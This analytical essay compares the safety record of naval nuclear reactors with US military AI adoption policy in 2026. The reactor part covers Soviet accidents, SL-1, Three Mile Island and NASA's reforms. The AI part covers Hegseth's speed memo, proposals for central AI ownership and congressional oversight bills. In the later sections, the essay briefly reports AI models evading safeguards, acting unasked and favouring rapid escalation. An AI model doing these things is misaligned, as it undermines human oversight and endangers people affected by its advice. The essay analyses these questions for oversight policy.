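*Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996) counts 16 reactor accidents in about 7,700 reactor-years on Soviet and Russian ships through 1994, and none in about 4,100 reactor-years on American, British and French ships. Nine of the accidents were cooling failures, five were runaway chain reactions and two were unclear. If both groups had the same accident rate per reactor-year, the chance that all 16 would happen on Soviet or Russian ships would be (7,700/11,800)^16, or about 1 in 900. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, although a clean record on its own would be weak evidence of safety.

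Secrecy might explain some of the difference between the US and Soviet records. Ølgaard warned that the US Navy may have been better at avoiding publicity. But it would have had to hide seven or eight reactor accidents to match the Soviet rate, and the Soviet count is probably incomplete too. *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines* (Alimov, 2003) describes a Russian journalist's attempt to force the defense ministry to release its accident records for 1961 to 1985.

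On July 4, 1961, *K-19*, the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles, was on an exercise in the North Atlantic when a pipe cracked in the system that kept its cooling water under pressure. The water boiled and the reactor shut itself down, but fission products kept heating the fuel. Sources disagree about whether the emergency cooling system failed or the builders had left it out to save time. The crew built one from the drinking-water supply and pipes taken from other equipment, including the weapons. Teams of three welded it in the reactor compartment for five to ten minutes at a time, wearing raincoats and gas masks. It worked, but seven men died of radiation sickness within about ten days, and an officer died three months later. Some Western estimates of the death toll are as high as 30.

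The crack probably dated from the reactor's first pressure test, when faulty gauges let the pressure reach twice the design limit. The captain was in charge of the test and did not report the mistake, so nobody made the repairs. *K-19* used pressurized water, like *Nautilus*, but that choice of coolant did not protect it from poor testing and a missing or broken backup.

*K-27* is a much better case for technological conservatism. A molten alloy of lead and bismuth cooled its two reactors. Steam leaking from the steam generators reacted with the alloy to form oxide particles that could clog the core, so the alloy needed regular cleaning. A cleaning was due in May 1968, but the Soviet navy ordered the submarine to join an exercise and overruled its officers' protests. On May 24, during a run at full power, particles blocked the flow through part of one core and damaged at least a fifth of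 its fuel elements. Early Russian accounts gave five deaths, including a man who suffocated in his gas mask. Later ones gave nine, and Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events* adds 83 injuries.

Rickover had removed the sodium reactor from *Seawolf* ten years earlier, also after leaks in the steam system. The Soviet navy later built the fast, deep-diving Alfa class with reactors cooled by a lead-bismuth alloy. The alloy melts at about 125 degrees Celsius, and in at least two Alfas it froze inside the reactor system.

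*Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants* (Reistad and Ølgaard, 2006) gives a rate of 0.71 accidents per submarine for liquid-metal boats, compared with 0.33 for the first generation of other submarines, 0.10 for the second and 0.07 for the third. These figures are rough. The Soviet Union built fewer than ten liquid-metal boats, so one or two accidents more or less would change their rate a great deal. Newer submarines had also had fewer years in which to have an accident. And the rates seem to count only a short list of serious accidents, because the report's table of 110 incidents gives more than one per boat for the first generation. Still, the figures support caution about exotic coolants, and they suggest that the Soviet navy made its water-cooled submarines much safer without changing the type of reactor.

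The worst accident happened in port. On August 10, 1985, workers at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, had just refueled *K-431*, which had ordinary pressurized-water reactors. One reactor's lid was not seated properly, so they lifted it again with a crane. They had left the control rods attached to the lid, against the rules, and had misplaced the beam meant to stop it from rising too far. The rods came out with the lid, and the chain reaction grew out of control. The steam explosion threw fuel out of the submarine and killed ten people. By one count, about 290 people received significant doses of radiation, though the Russian navy calculated that only a handful of the doses were high.

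Almost the same thing had happened 20 years earlier. In February 1965, after a refueling on *K-11*, a crane lifted a reactor's lid too high with the rods attached. The accident injured seven people. According to one account, the workers did not understand what had happened and repeated the lift a few days later, with the same result.

All five of the Soviet navy's runaway chain reactions happened while the reactor was shut down for refueling, repairs or tests and its neutron counters were not working. The ownership explanation fits this pattern best. In the American program, one office writes the refueling rules for every yard and would have had 20 years to make sure that nobody could repeat an earlier mistake in lifting a reactor lid. Public accounts do not make clear who was responsible for this in the Soviet Union.

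Training probably mattered too. In July 1979 an operator on another Soviet submarine, *K-116*, switched off the main cooling pumps by mistake. The emergency cooling failed, in the confusion nobody restarted the pumps, and part of the fuel melted. A better-trained crew might have prevented the damage, but working emergency cooling might have too.

### How each navy changed its designs

The Soviet navy had reasons to take risks because it was behind the US Navy. *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations* (Bierly, Gallagher and Spender, 2008) compared how the two countries developed attack submarines from 1970 to 2000. Unlike Bierly and Spender's 1995 study of submarine culture, it included a less successful program for comparison.

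Researchers found that the US Navy followed a "platform strategy". It kept a basic design for a long time and improved it in modules, which engineers could change without redesigning the rest. The Soviets built several types of submarine to test new ideas, and pushed the limits of performance and manufacturing.

When the US Navy wanted its Los Angeles-class submarines to carry more missiles, it added vertical launch tubes to later ships of the class, whereas the Soviets designed separate large submarines to attack American carriers with missiles. A new fault is easier to trace when only one part of a familiar ship has changed, and crews and shipyards can still use what they learned from the older ships. A new type of submarine has more of the complexity that worried Perrow.

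Bierly and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy can get in the way of radical changes and make a fleet less flexible. The Soviets gained a lot from taking risks, including submarines that were faster and could dive deeper than any in the US fleet. According to *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations* (2014), an Oxford University Press article on the follow-up research, the last Soviet class before the country collapsed largely matched the Los Angeles class. But the Soviets had at least 15 accidents after 1963 that sank a submarine or badly damaged its reactor, and by 1990 they had retired all but one of the Alfas.

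The article gives four reasons for the better American record: more open communication, power spread among more people, officials who dealt with several organizations at once, and Rickover's advocacy of safety. The spread of power seems to conflict with the ownership explanation, which credits one office with unusual power. The two are compatible if Rickover controlled the reactors while Congress, the shipyards and the rest of the Navy limited what anyone could do with the submarine as a whole. The comparison cannot show which reason mattered most, because the two navies differed in all four.

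There is also broader evidence that new designs cause problems. *Silent Dangers* (Benda, Chandra and colleagues, 2019), a student project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lists about 500 failures on 226 nuclear submarines from six countries. In this list, newer classes had more failures, and more serious ones, early in their service. The list includes collisions and fires and depends on public sources, so it is better evidence about submarines in general than about reactors.

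### The Army's SL-1 reactor

Many national differences, from shipyard quality to politics, confound the Soviet comparison. Comparing Naval Reactors with the Army's SL-1 reactor avoids most of them, because SL-1 was also a US military reactor from the same period, under the same Atomic Energy Commission.

The Army wanted small power plants that soldiers could assemble and run at remote Arctic radar stations. Argonne National Laboratory designed a prototype in which water boiled in the core and the steam drove the turbine directly, which saved the weight of a second loop. Argonne handed the finished plant to a contractor, Combustion Engineering, which ran it with crews from the Army, Air Force and Navy. The crews trained for several months in Virginia before they came to Idaho. The reactor first ran in August 1958.

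Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* (2024) describes the night of January 3, 1961. The plant was shut down for maintenance, and the day shift had disconnected the control rods from the motors that moved them. Three servicemen, alone on the site, came in to reconnect them. Someone had to stand on top of the reactor and lift each rod by hand about three inches, which was a safe distance, so that a gripper could catch the ball at its end. But the rods had been sticking in recent weeks, perhaps because other parts of the core had bowed and were squeezing them.

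At 9:01 p.m. the central rod came up much too far. Engineers later found it jammed 20 inches out, in a core whose fuel was less than 28 inches long. This rod affected the chain reaction so strongly that pulling it alone could start the reactor. The reactor went "prompt critical", meaning the neutrons released at the instant of fission were enough by themselves to make the reaction grow. Normally a reactor also depends on a small share of neutrons that appear seconds later, and this delay makes it slow enough to control. In about four milliseconds the heat turned the water around the fuel to steam. The steam drove the water above it into the lid hard enough to throw the whole reactor vessel nine feet into the air, and all three men died.

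Investigators concluded that one of the men had pulled the rod out by hand, but nobody knows why he pulled it so far. He may have been tugging at a stuck rod that suddenly came free. Whatever the reason, a design that lets one arm movement start a reactor leaves very little margin for a mistake. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2024), a commissioner later told Congress that no future design would allow moving a single rod to start a reactor.

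Supervision was also weak, partly on purpose. According to the investigators' report, quoted in the encyclopedia article *SL-1*, the contractor's project manager had recently been spending half his time in Connecticut. The contractor was supposed to supervise any shift that did non-routine work, but officials at the commission and in the Army opposed putting supervisors on routine night shifts because they wanted to see how the plant ran with only military personnel. The commissioner blamed the contractor for letting unqualified people make operating decisions. The investigators also found that the commission had not clearly assigned responsibility for continuing safety reviews and inspections, and thought that a clear assignment might have prevented the accident.

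This is close to the arrangement Rickover warned Congress about, with one organization designing the reactor, another running it, a third supplying the crew and nobody clearly responsible for checking it. An owner like Naval Reactors would have heard about the sticking rods and had the power to stop the work. SL-1 therefore supports the ownership explanation, but other explanations also fit. Rickover's engineers would probably have objected to the rod design too, which supports conservatism, and a crew drilled in asking what each step could do might have been more suspicious of a stuck rod.

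### Navy-trained operators at Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island is nearly the reverse of SL-1, because its crew had the Navy's training but not its organization. All four operators on duty in the control room when the accident began, at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, had served in the nuclear Navy.

A relief valve stuck open, and the water level in the pressurizer rose even as the reactor lost coolant. A light on the control panel had gone out when the valve was signaled to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Within minutes they sharply reduced the emergency water supply. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak by closing a second valve, and by then the core was badly damaged.

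The operators were following a well-learned rule never to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid". The rule is sensible on a submarine, where a swing in pressure can damage the pipes. It is more dangerous in a large power station, because more heat remains after shutdown and operators have less time to discover that they have misread a gauge. Ølgaard puts this heat at 6 to 7 percent of the previous power level immediately after a reactor stops. The Three Mile Island reactor could produce about 2,770 megawatts of heat, so roughly 170 to 190 megawatts would remain. An early Soviet submarine reactor produced only 72 megawatts at full power, according to Reistad and Ølgaard.

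The operators' civilian training had also taught them to keep the pressurizer from filling, so the Navy was not solely to blame for the habit. The simulator they practiced on could not reproduce what they saw that morning. They worked at a new plant, with new procedures and instructors, and had been away from the Navy's drills and inspections for years.

The plant's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, already knew about the danger. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, and the operators there also cut back the water. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but the company had not passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island when their valve failed 18 months later.

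So the Navy's training did not transfer well without the rest of the system. The Navy does not seem to expect it to, since it makes sailors requalify completely whenever they join another ship, even one with a similar reactor. Training may still be necessary to the safety record. Operators with no reactor experience might have done worse than these four, who on a Navy ship would also have had procedures written for their plant and an office responsible for telling them about Davis-Besse.

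### NASA's attempt to copy the program

NASA started comparing itself with the Navy in August 2002, six months before it lost the shuttle *Columbia*. Its team looked first at SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, and then at Naval Reactors. In its report, NASA (2003) credited Naval Reactors with long relationships with three main contractors and a few critical suppliers. Major decisions there also needed the agreement of the project's manager and every technical manager whose equipment they affected. The team suggested that NASA strengthen its own engineering groups and give independent technical and safety organizations a larger role in critical decisions.

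The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) similarly thought that NASA's organization had as much to do with the accident as the foam that hit the shuttle. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers wanted pictures of the damage but could not get them.

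The most important difference the board found was in who could waive a technical requirement. In the shuttle program, the managers responsible for cost and schedule also controlled engineering and safety decisions. In the Navy's programs, a separate technical authority owned the requirements, and a project manager could not waive them to meet a deadline. The board called this separation crucial. At Naval Reactors, the separation exists below the director, who is responsible for both building and regulating reactors. The engineers who own a requirement do not work for the manager who wants the exception. The board's praise therefore applies to the office's internal organization and does not settle whether the office needs an outside regulator.

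NASA had also been giving up its technical ownership. In 1996 it began moving most shuttle operations to a single contractor, and in the process it cut tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and lost much of its in-house expertise. This fits the ownership explanation imperfectly, because NASA lost *Challenger* ten years before that contract, when it still had more of its own engineers.

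One of the board's examples was Naval Reactors' training on the *Challenger* accident, which it had given to more than 5,000 of its people since 1996. Senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session in 2003. The board found that NASA had not made similar use of its own accidents in training new engineers.

There is good reason to be careful with the board's praise, though, because the board was comparing NASA's actual behavior with what was partly the Navy's description of itself. NASA's managers had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, and the board found that this was not true. Naval Reactors' officials described their organization in very similar terms. The board could check NASA's account against the records of a fatal accident, but it had no naval reactor accident to investigate.

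The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation and reported that 2.9 percent of the Air Force launches the corporation checked had failed, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. Commercial companies may have been flying newer rockets, so the checks may not explain the whole difference. But the example shows that the board was recommending independent technical judgment in general, not only the Navy's version of it.

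NASA adopted some of this. In 2003 it set up an engineering and safety center in Virginia to investigate technical problems independently of its projects. In 2005 it gave authority over technical requirements to its chief engineer, who passed it on to senior specialists called warrant holders. The Navy had a similar system, which the benchmarking team had planned to study further. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, took over that April, and within about a year NASA had replaced the warrant holders with a system that kept technical authority separate but ran it through the engineering departments of its field centers.

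The changes were tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching *Discovery* because they worried that more foam might come off the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their objections but decided to launch, partly because the crew could wait on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well. This was an improvement on 2003, when the engineers' concerns had hardly reached senior management, but the person making the final decision still had a schedule to meet.

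The shuttle flew 22 more times after *Columbia* and retired in 2011 without another fatal accident. That is only weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of flying 22 more without a loss was about two in three.

### Which explanation each case favors

| Case | Like Naval Reactors | Unlike Naval Reactors | Explanation it favors |
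|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet water-cooled submarines | Type of reactor and ship | Haste, weak backup cooling, repeated refueling accident | Ownership, then conservatism |
| *K-27* and the Alfas | Military submarines | Liquid-metal coolant | Conservatism |
| SL-1 | Country, period, military crew | Rod design, divided responsibility | Ownership, then conservatism |
| Three Mile Island | Type of reactor, operators' first training | Much larger plant, separate owner and manufacturer | Ownership; counts against training alone |
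| NASA | Government engineers, large contractors | Thin margins, managers who could waive rules | Ownership, but weakly |

Central ownership does best in this table, but the table is biased in its favor. Every organization in it had an accident, and after an accident investigators can nearly always find a warning that went to the wrong person or a task that nobody was clearly responsible for. Responsibility may be just as divided in many organizations that have had no accidents, but nobody has investigated them.

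American civilian nuclear power lacks the single owner that Rickover thought essential, yet no American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, in well over 4,000 reactor-years. After that accident, the industry improved its training and began sharing reports of problems much more widely, so it may have found another way to get warnings to the people who need them. If so, a single powerful office is not the only way to do this.

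The five cases differ in too many ways to show how much each cause contributed to safety. They are more useful for ruling out simple explanations, because that takes only one clear counterexample. *K-19* and *K-431* had accidents despite using pressurized-water reactors, and Three Mile Island had one despite employing Navy-trained staff, so neither the reactor type nor the training is enough to ensure safety.

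## Two views of how armed forces should adopt AI

A few naval officers have proposed central ownership of military AI, an arrangement that may have helped keep the Navy's reactors safe. Since January 2026, however, the Pentagon has ordered its offices to field AI as quickly as they can and to leave more of the decisions to small teams.

### The January 2026 memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out this policy on January 9 in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). (President Trump gave the Defense Department that name by executive order in 2025, but only Congress can change its legal name.) Hegseth describes military AI as a race that the fastest side will win, and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

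In its most concrete order, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which ran the department's shared AI programs, to arrange for the latest frontier models to reach the force within 30 days of their public release. He also made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. By comparison, the Navy's engineers had about a year and a half to study a prototype reactor at full power before *Nautilus* sailed.

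The memo also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, contracting, hiring, testing, certification and the approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. For testing, this could mean removing whatever slows it down or removing tests that slow down other work. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second meaning. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that three days later Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that such barriers were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

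In the memo's most quoted line, Hegseth tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without defining alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behavior matches what its designers and users intend, but in an office it can just mean agreement among departments. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* uses the researchers' sense. The surrounding paragraph is about cycle times and adoption rates, so Hegseth may have meant agreement among departments, or both. Either way, he wanted people to go ahead before they had settled their doubts.

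The policy covers combat as well as office software. One of the memo's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Each project has a single accountable leader and had six months to demonstrate something to its users. Hegseth preferred competition among small teams to central planning, and said future funding would depend mainly on how much people used a system and how much it helped their missions.

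Another memo issued the same day did centralize some authority. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the memo abolished three overlapping committees and made the under secretary for research and engineering the department's only chief technology officer. The under secretary's new action group sets technical direction, as Rickover's headquarters did, but its other main job is to clear obstacles for people with new products.

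In July the Navy adopted its own strategy, which repeats the line about imperfect alignment. According to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), the service will "push risk determinations to the lowest level". Naval Reactors, which is part of the Navy, keeps such decisions at headquarters. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that the strategy also calls for an AI War Council by the end of December 2026. The council would approve in advance changes that the Navy might want to make in wartime to its rules for sharing data, classifying data and deploying AI.

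### The argument for speed

The first argument for this policy is that rivals are pursuing military AI too. The Decoder reports that researchers at Georgetown University analyzed thousands of purchasing requests from the Chinese military and found that it was testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. If China will field these systems whatever the United States does, American caution cannot keep AI out of a war between them and can only leave American forces with older software.

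Delay can also lead to deaths. The memo does not put it this way, but this is the most natural defense of the claim that moving slowly is the greater risk. In the foreword to the Navy's strategy, Acting Secretary Hung Cao wrote that naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies in 2026. Suppose a new model would let a destroyer's crew recognize an incoming missile ten seconds sooner. Each month of review is then another month that crews at sea go without those ten seconds. If a missile gets through, investigators will probably look at the ship and its crew, and nobody will blame the reviewers. An organization that counts only the harm done by new equipment will therefore tend to review for too long.

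The third claim is that people learn more from using a system than from studying it. The Navy's strategy measures progress by how long it takes to turn new data into a response in battle. GovCIO Media's *Navy CTO* quotes the strategy's prediction that in a long war "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy". Rickover's history gives the claim some support. People found the leaking condenser tube and failed steam generator control in the *Nautilus* prototype by running the plant hard for days. But they ran it in Idaho, where they could shut it down safely, while the memo calls for giving new systems directly to operators.

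How well people learn from use also depends on how often a fault appears and whether anyone notices it. If a million people each use a chatbot once a day, a one-in-a-million fault will appear about once a day. A weapon that fails once in a thousand uses has a 90 percent chance of working every time in its first hundred uses. And if an AI system recommends the wrong building as a target, the people who strike it may never find out. Learning by use is therefore a good argument for releasing office tools quickly, but a much weaker one for systems that help choose targets, unless the military first uses them heavily in exercises and simulations. The memo includes a project called Ender's Foundry to speed up simulation.

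### The Pentagon's AI organizations in December 2026

The most visible product of the policy is GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's more than three million personnel access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By June 2026 it had 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at launch, according to The Decoder. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT became available there on August 31. Hegseth had said in January that Grok would go live that month, so it was about seven months late. Both models had clearance to handle sensitive but unclassified information, and getting it may explain some of the delay. A dispute over limits on military use kept Anthropic's Claude off the site.

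In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chief Digital and AI Office, which is in charge of the military's adoption of AI, became the Super Intelligence Office, though the new name did not reflect any technical milestone.

Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's website now names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. In November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for combining intelligence and commanding forces. An anonymous source said that the Army colonel in charge had left the job and that several other senior posts were empty. Hegseth's memo had promised single accountable leaders, and Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that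 the identity of Maven's leader "isn't a minor detail". The Pentagon may well have put a specific person in charge of Maven and not want to say who it is.

On September 30, Hegseth announced a larger organization, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters with some of the powers of a military service. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former energy trader, leads Project Agincourt, the team setting it up. Vincent (2026) obtained the team's schedule, dated November 30, for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Under the schedule, the Pentagon has until January 7, 2027, to send Trump a nominee for commander, and the command should begin limited operations by October 1. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but according to the schedule, Hegseth can delegate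 his existing powers if Congress does not act.

This arrangement, with one leader, special legal powers and a deadline, is the closest in form that the Pentagon has come to Rickover's. But the command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly. None of the deadlines Vincent reports concerns safety rules or the power to reject a system. Like Rickover, the commander would have a duty to deliver equipment, but might not have the authority Rickover had to keep it off ships until it was ready.

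### Who would be AI's Rickover?

In War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, naval flight officer Connor McLemore and nuclear submarine officer Eric Jimenez proposed a leader like Rickover for naval AI. They wrote while the Pentagon was still setting up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and they mainly complained that the Navy was adopting AI too slowly. Its AI projects were small and scientific, and older programs kept getting funded ahead of them. No officer answered to the Chief of Naval Operations for getting AI into combat systems.

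McLemore and Jimenez wanted the Navy to create a major AI organization led by one person with a background in both AI and military operations. This leader would control its structure, its training and whom it admitted. Rickover had drawn some of his authority from the Atomic Energy Commission, and they hoped the new joint center could give the AI leader similar authority. They also wanted military officers, not the companies that build the systems, to oversee AI weapons.

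Their training plan borrows heavily from the nuclear program. Sailors would study the basic theory of AI before they learned to operate a particular system, and would earn bonuses like the "nuke pay" that keeps reactor operators in the Navy. Instructors would teach them not to trust algorithms blindly. McLemore and Jimenez also identified a difference from reactors. Shutting down a malfunctioning AI system may be the best way to avoid killing civilians or friendly troops, but doing so during a fight may leave the ship defenseless. Operators would need to understand the system well enough to judge which danger was worse.

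The essay overstates the safety record. It credits the Navy's nuclear ships with more than 6,200 reactor-years "without a single radiological incident", but the program itself keeps a count of what it calls incidents. Safety is not the essay's main reason for praising Rickover. It opens by noting that he got a nuclear submarine to sea in less than eight years, and ends by calling for someone to be accountable for "operationalizing" naval AI, or putting it into use.

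Ryan Hilger, a Navy engineering officer who had served on submarines, drew on the same history in 2018. He thought AI resembled naval nuclear propulsion or satellite navigation more than nuclear weapons, because it would change how forces operated but not the nature of war. He praised Rickover for starting with a submarine plant, the hardest to design, so that larger, simpler plants could follow. Hilger noted that Rickover had survived because one admiral believed in him and protected him from attempts to end his project. He thought military AI would need a similar champion and "a willingness to accept failure".

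That phrase could have appeared in Hegseth's memo. Hilger did not discuss reactor safety or ask for an office that could refuse to field a system. But he expected slower progress than Hegseth does, because new technologies had typically taken 10 to 20 years to produce a new form of warfare. The Decoder reports that eight years later, the US military used Claude to analyze targets and plan strikes against Iran.

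*Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power* (Clare, 2026) gives a good example of how Rickover's authority made him faster, though it does not discuss AI. The uranium fuel needed a metal coating that would resist corrosion and absorb few neutrons. Zirconium was the best candidate, but in nature it comes mixed with hafnium, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and people had separated the two only in experiments. Rickover expected to build a fleet, so he made his contractors work out large-scale production at the start. It would have been easier to purify enough for the first few reactors and leave the rest to someone else, and someone responsible for only the first submarine would have had little reason to do more.

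Supporters of a Rickover for AI can therefore argue that central authority need not slow things down. Hegseth and Rickover also agree that one person should answer for a project, but they differ on how much. The leaders of Hegseth's projects report each month on progress and speed, while Rickover remained responsible for a reactor through decades of operation and then for its disposal.

### Dietterich's condition

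Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, made an argument for caution that does not depend on Rickover. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) starts from the observation that powerful technology magnifies human mistakes. A person or a program can do far more damage by making an error with a weapon system than without one. Dietterich concluded that in any high-risk use, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organization.

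He said such organizations share five habits. They assume that they have not yet seen every way their system can fail, and treat a long run without failures as a warning that they may have stopped looking. They look for competing explanations of anything odd. A few people always keep track of what the whole system is doing. Teams practice improvising together, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

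Dietterich wanted AI systems to support these habits by watching for anomalies in their own behavior and in that of the people around them. He wanted them to have the power to stop an operation if a team was becoming careless or overconfident. He also wanted them to be understandable enough for their human teammates to predict what they would do, which is hard for opaque AI to achieve.

His most demanding conclusion was that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. His example was face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding warrants. It also gave 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its matches were wrong. Officers with time to check each match can use such a system well, but a lone officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, cannot. The software could be identical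 in both cases, so testing it alone would not show which use was safe.

This standard is stricter than anything in the January memo, but it is not an argument for copying Naval Reactors' structure. Dietterich wanted the people with the right expertise to make each decision, and news of near misses to spread through the whole organization without following a fixed path. Many small teams could in principle work this way, but they would need time to practice, and a new model every few months might change the system's behavior before they had learned it.

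### The bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in 2026 would give the Pentagon more control over the AI it buys. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 8, 2026) describes the more recent one, from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. The bill would apply mainly to companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would also have to report security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and worrying model behavior within seven days of judging it material. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still correct.

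This would address one weakness of the current policy, since a military that installs a new model within 30 days has little time to find the model's faults itself. But as Vincent describes it, the bill creates a duty to report but no power to approve or withdraw a model. When Naval Reactors learned of a faulty circuit in 2003, the office that received the report restricted how crews could operate their plants. Someone at the Pentagon would need similar authority to act on a company's warning about a model. A related but weaker House proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have the Pentagon write security guidance that AI contractors would not have to follow.

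Gillibrand's earlier Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, comes closer to technical authority. It lists "high-consequence" uses, including support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and some cyber operations. Nobody could deploy AI for these uses until a senior official confirmed in writing that the department had tested it realistically, documented how it could fail, trained its operators and planned for breakdowns. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment in each category and identify the people accountable for it. In an emergency, it could give notice up to 48 hours afterward.

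Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in statute, so it could not waive this bill's checks if the bill became law. That is probably the bill's most important effect. But the approving official would need high rank but no technical training. Hegseth could choose the under secretary for research and engineering, whom he has already told to set up the board.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to go further than current law and set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal force. Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that fully autonomous weapons are not new, and that the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of operation is the more urgent problem.

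### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about whether delay or failure does more harm. Let *D* be the harm from each month of waiting, *F* the harm from a serious failure, and *p* the amount by which a review lasting *t* months lowers the chance of that failure. The review is worth doing if *pF* is greater than *Dt*. If three months of review cut the chance of failure from 2 percent to 1 percent, the failure would have to be more than 300 times as harmful as a month's delay. Hardly any mistake in a travel form is that bad. A mistake in choosing targets might be, although war also makes waiting more harmful. In his memo, Hegseth states which side of this comparison is larger, but he gives no figures and applies the same answer to every use.

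The two sides also differ on whether the military can recover from its errors. People who favor speed can reasonably say that Rickover's caution suited a machine that was very hard to fix. Engineers can send a software repair to every ship in a day, while a melted reactor core may take years to clean up. But a repair does not undo the harm the software has already caused. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis automated defense system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Dietterich cites a report that the Navy then adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers, so it did learn from use, but only after those deaths. Vincent also mentions research in which AI models advising on military decisions tended to favor rapid escalation when time was short. A government may not be able to undo an attack made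 on such advice.

Finally, the two sides disagree about whether one office could oversee AI. Naval Reactors oversees only about a hundred reactors, nearly all of one type. AI is a general-purpose technology, and McLemore and Jimenez themselves compare it to electricity. An office that had to approve every use by three million people would either block most uses or approve them without reviewing them.

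Their comparison also suggests an answer, because the Navy did have an office for electricity. Rickover ran the electrical section of the Bureau of Ships during the Second World War. The section was responsible for electrical equipment on ships, not for every use of electricity in the Navy. An AI office could likewise be responsible for only the systems used in weapons and command, much as Gillibrand's bill covers only high-consequence uses.

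Even that might be too much work if each new model needed a fresh review. If three companies each released four models a year and the military used all of them in 50 high-consequence systems, the office would face 600 reviews a year, or more than two every working day. It could review each model once for all 50 systems, but Dietterich's face recognition example shows why that would miss some of the danger. Otherwise it would have to exempt the most dangerous systems from the 30-day deadline and let them keep older models for longer.

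## Which of the program's safety practices could survive opaque AI

Some of the practices credited with keeping naval reactors safe would work even if nobody understood the machine. An officer can order a shutdown without knowing what has gone wrong, so an armed force that adopts opaque AI could copy that power almost unchanged. Other practices depend on somebody understanding the machine. An engineer must know what load a pipe will carry to choose a safe thickness for it, and the armed force would have to find a substitute for that kind of knowledge.

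### Owning a system that somebody else trained

Technical ownership works at Naval Reactors because its engineers know at least as much about the reactors as the contractors do. The Pentagon's staff know far less about a frontier model than the company that trained it, and the company does not fully understand the model either. Hiring could bring the Pentagon closer to the company's level of understanding, but that understanding would still be incomplete.

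The Pentagon's 2026 break with Anthropic illustrates what a buyer controls. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for "all lawful purposes". When talks broke down, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two sides went to court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September 10. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, expected the rest to follow by the end of that month.

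So the Pentagon was able to stop using Anthropic's models, even though other suppliers had built them into their military software. But it could not keep using them on its own terms. It had not decided how Anthropic trained them, nor does it decide how other companies train the replacements.

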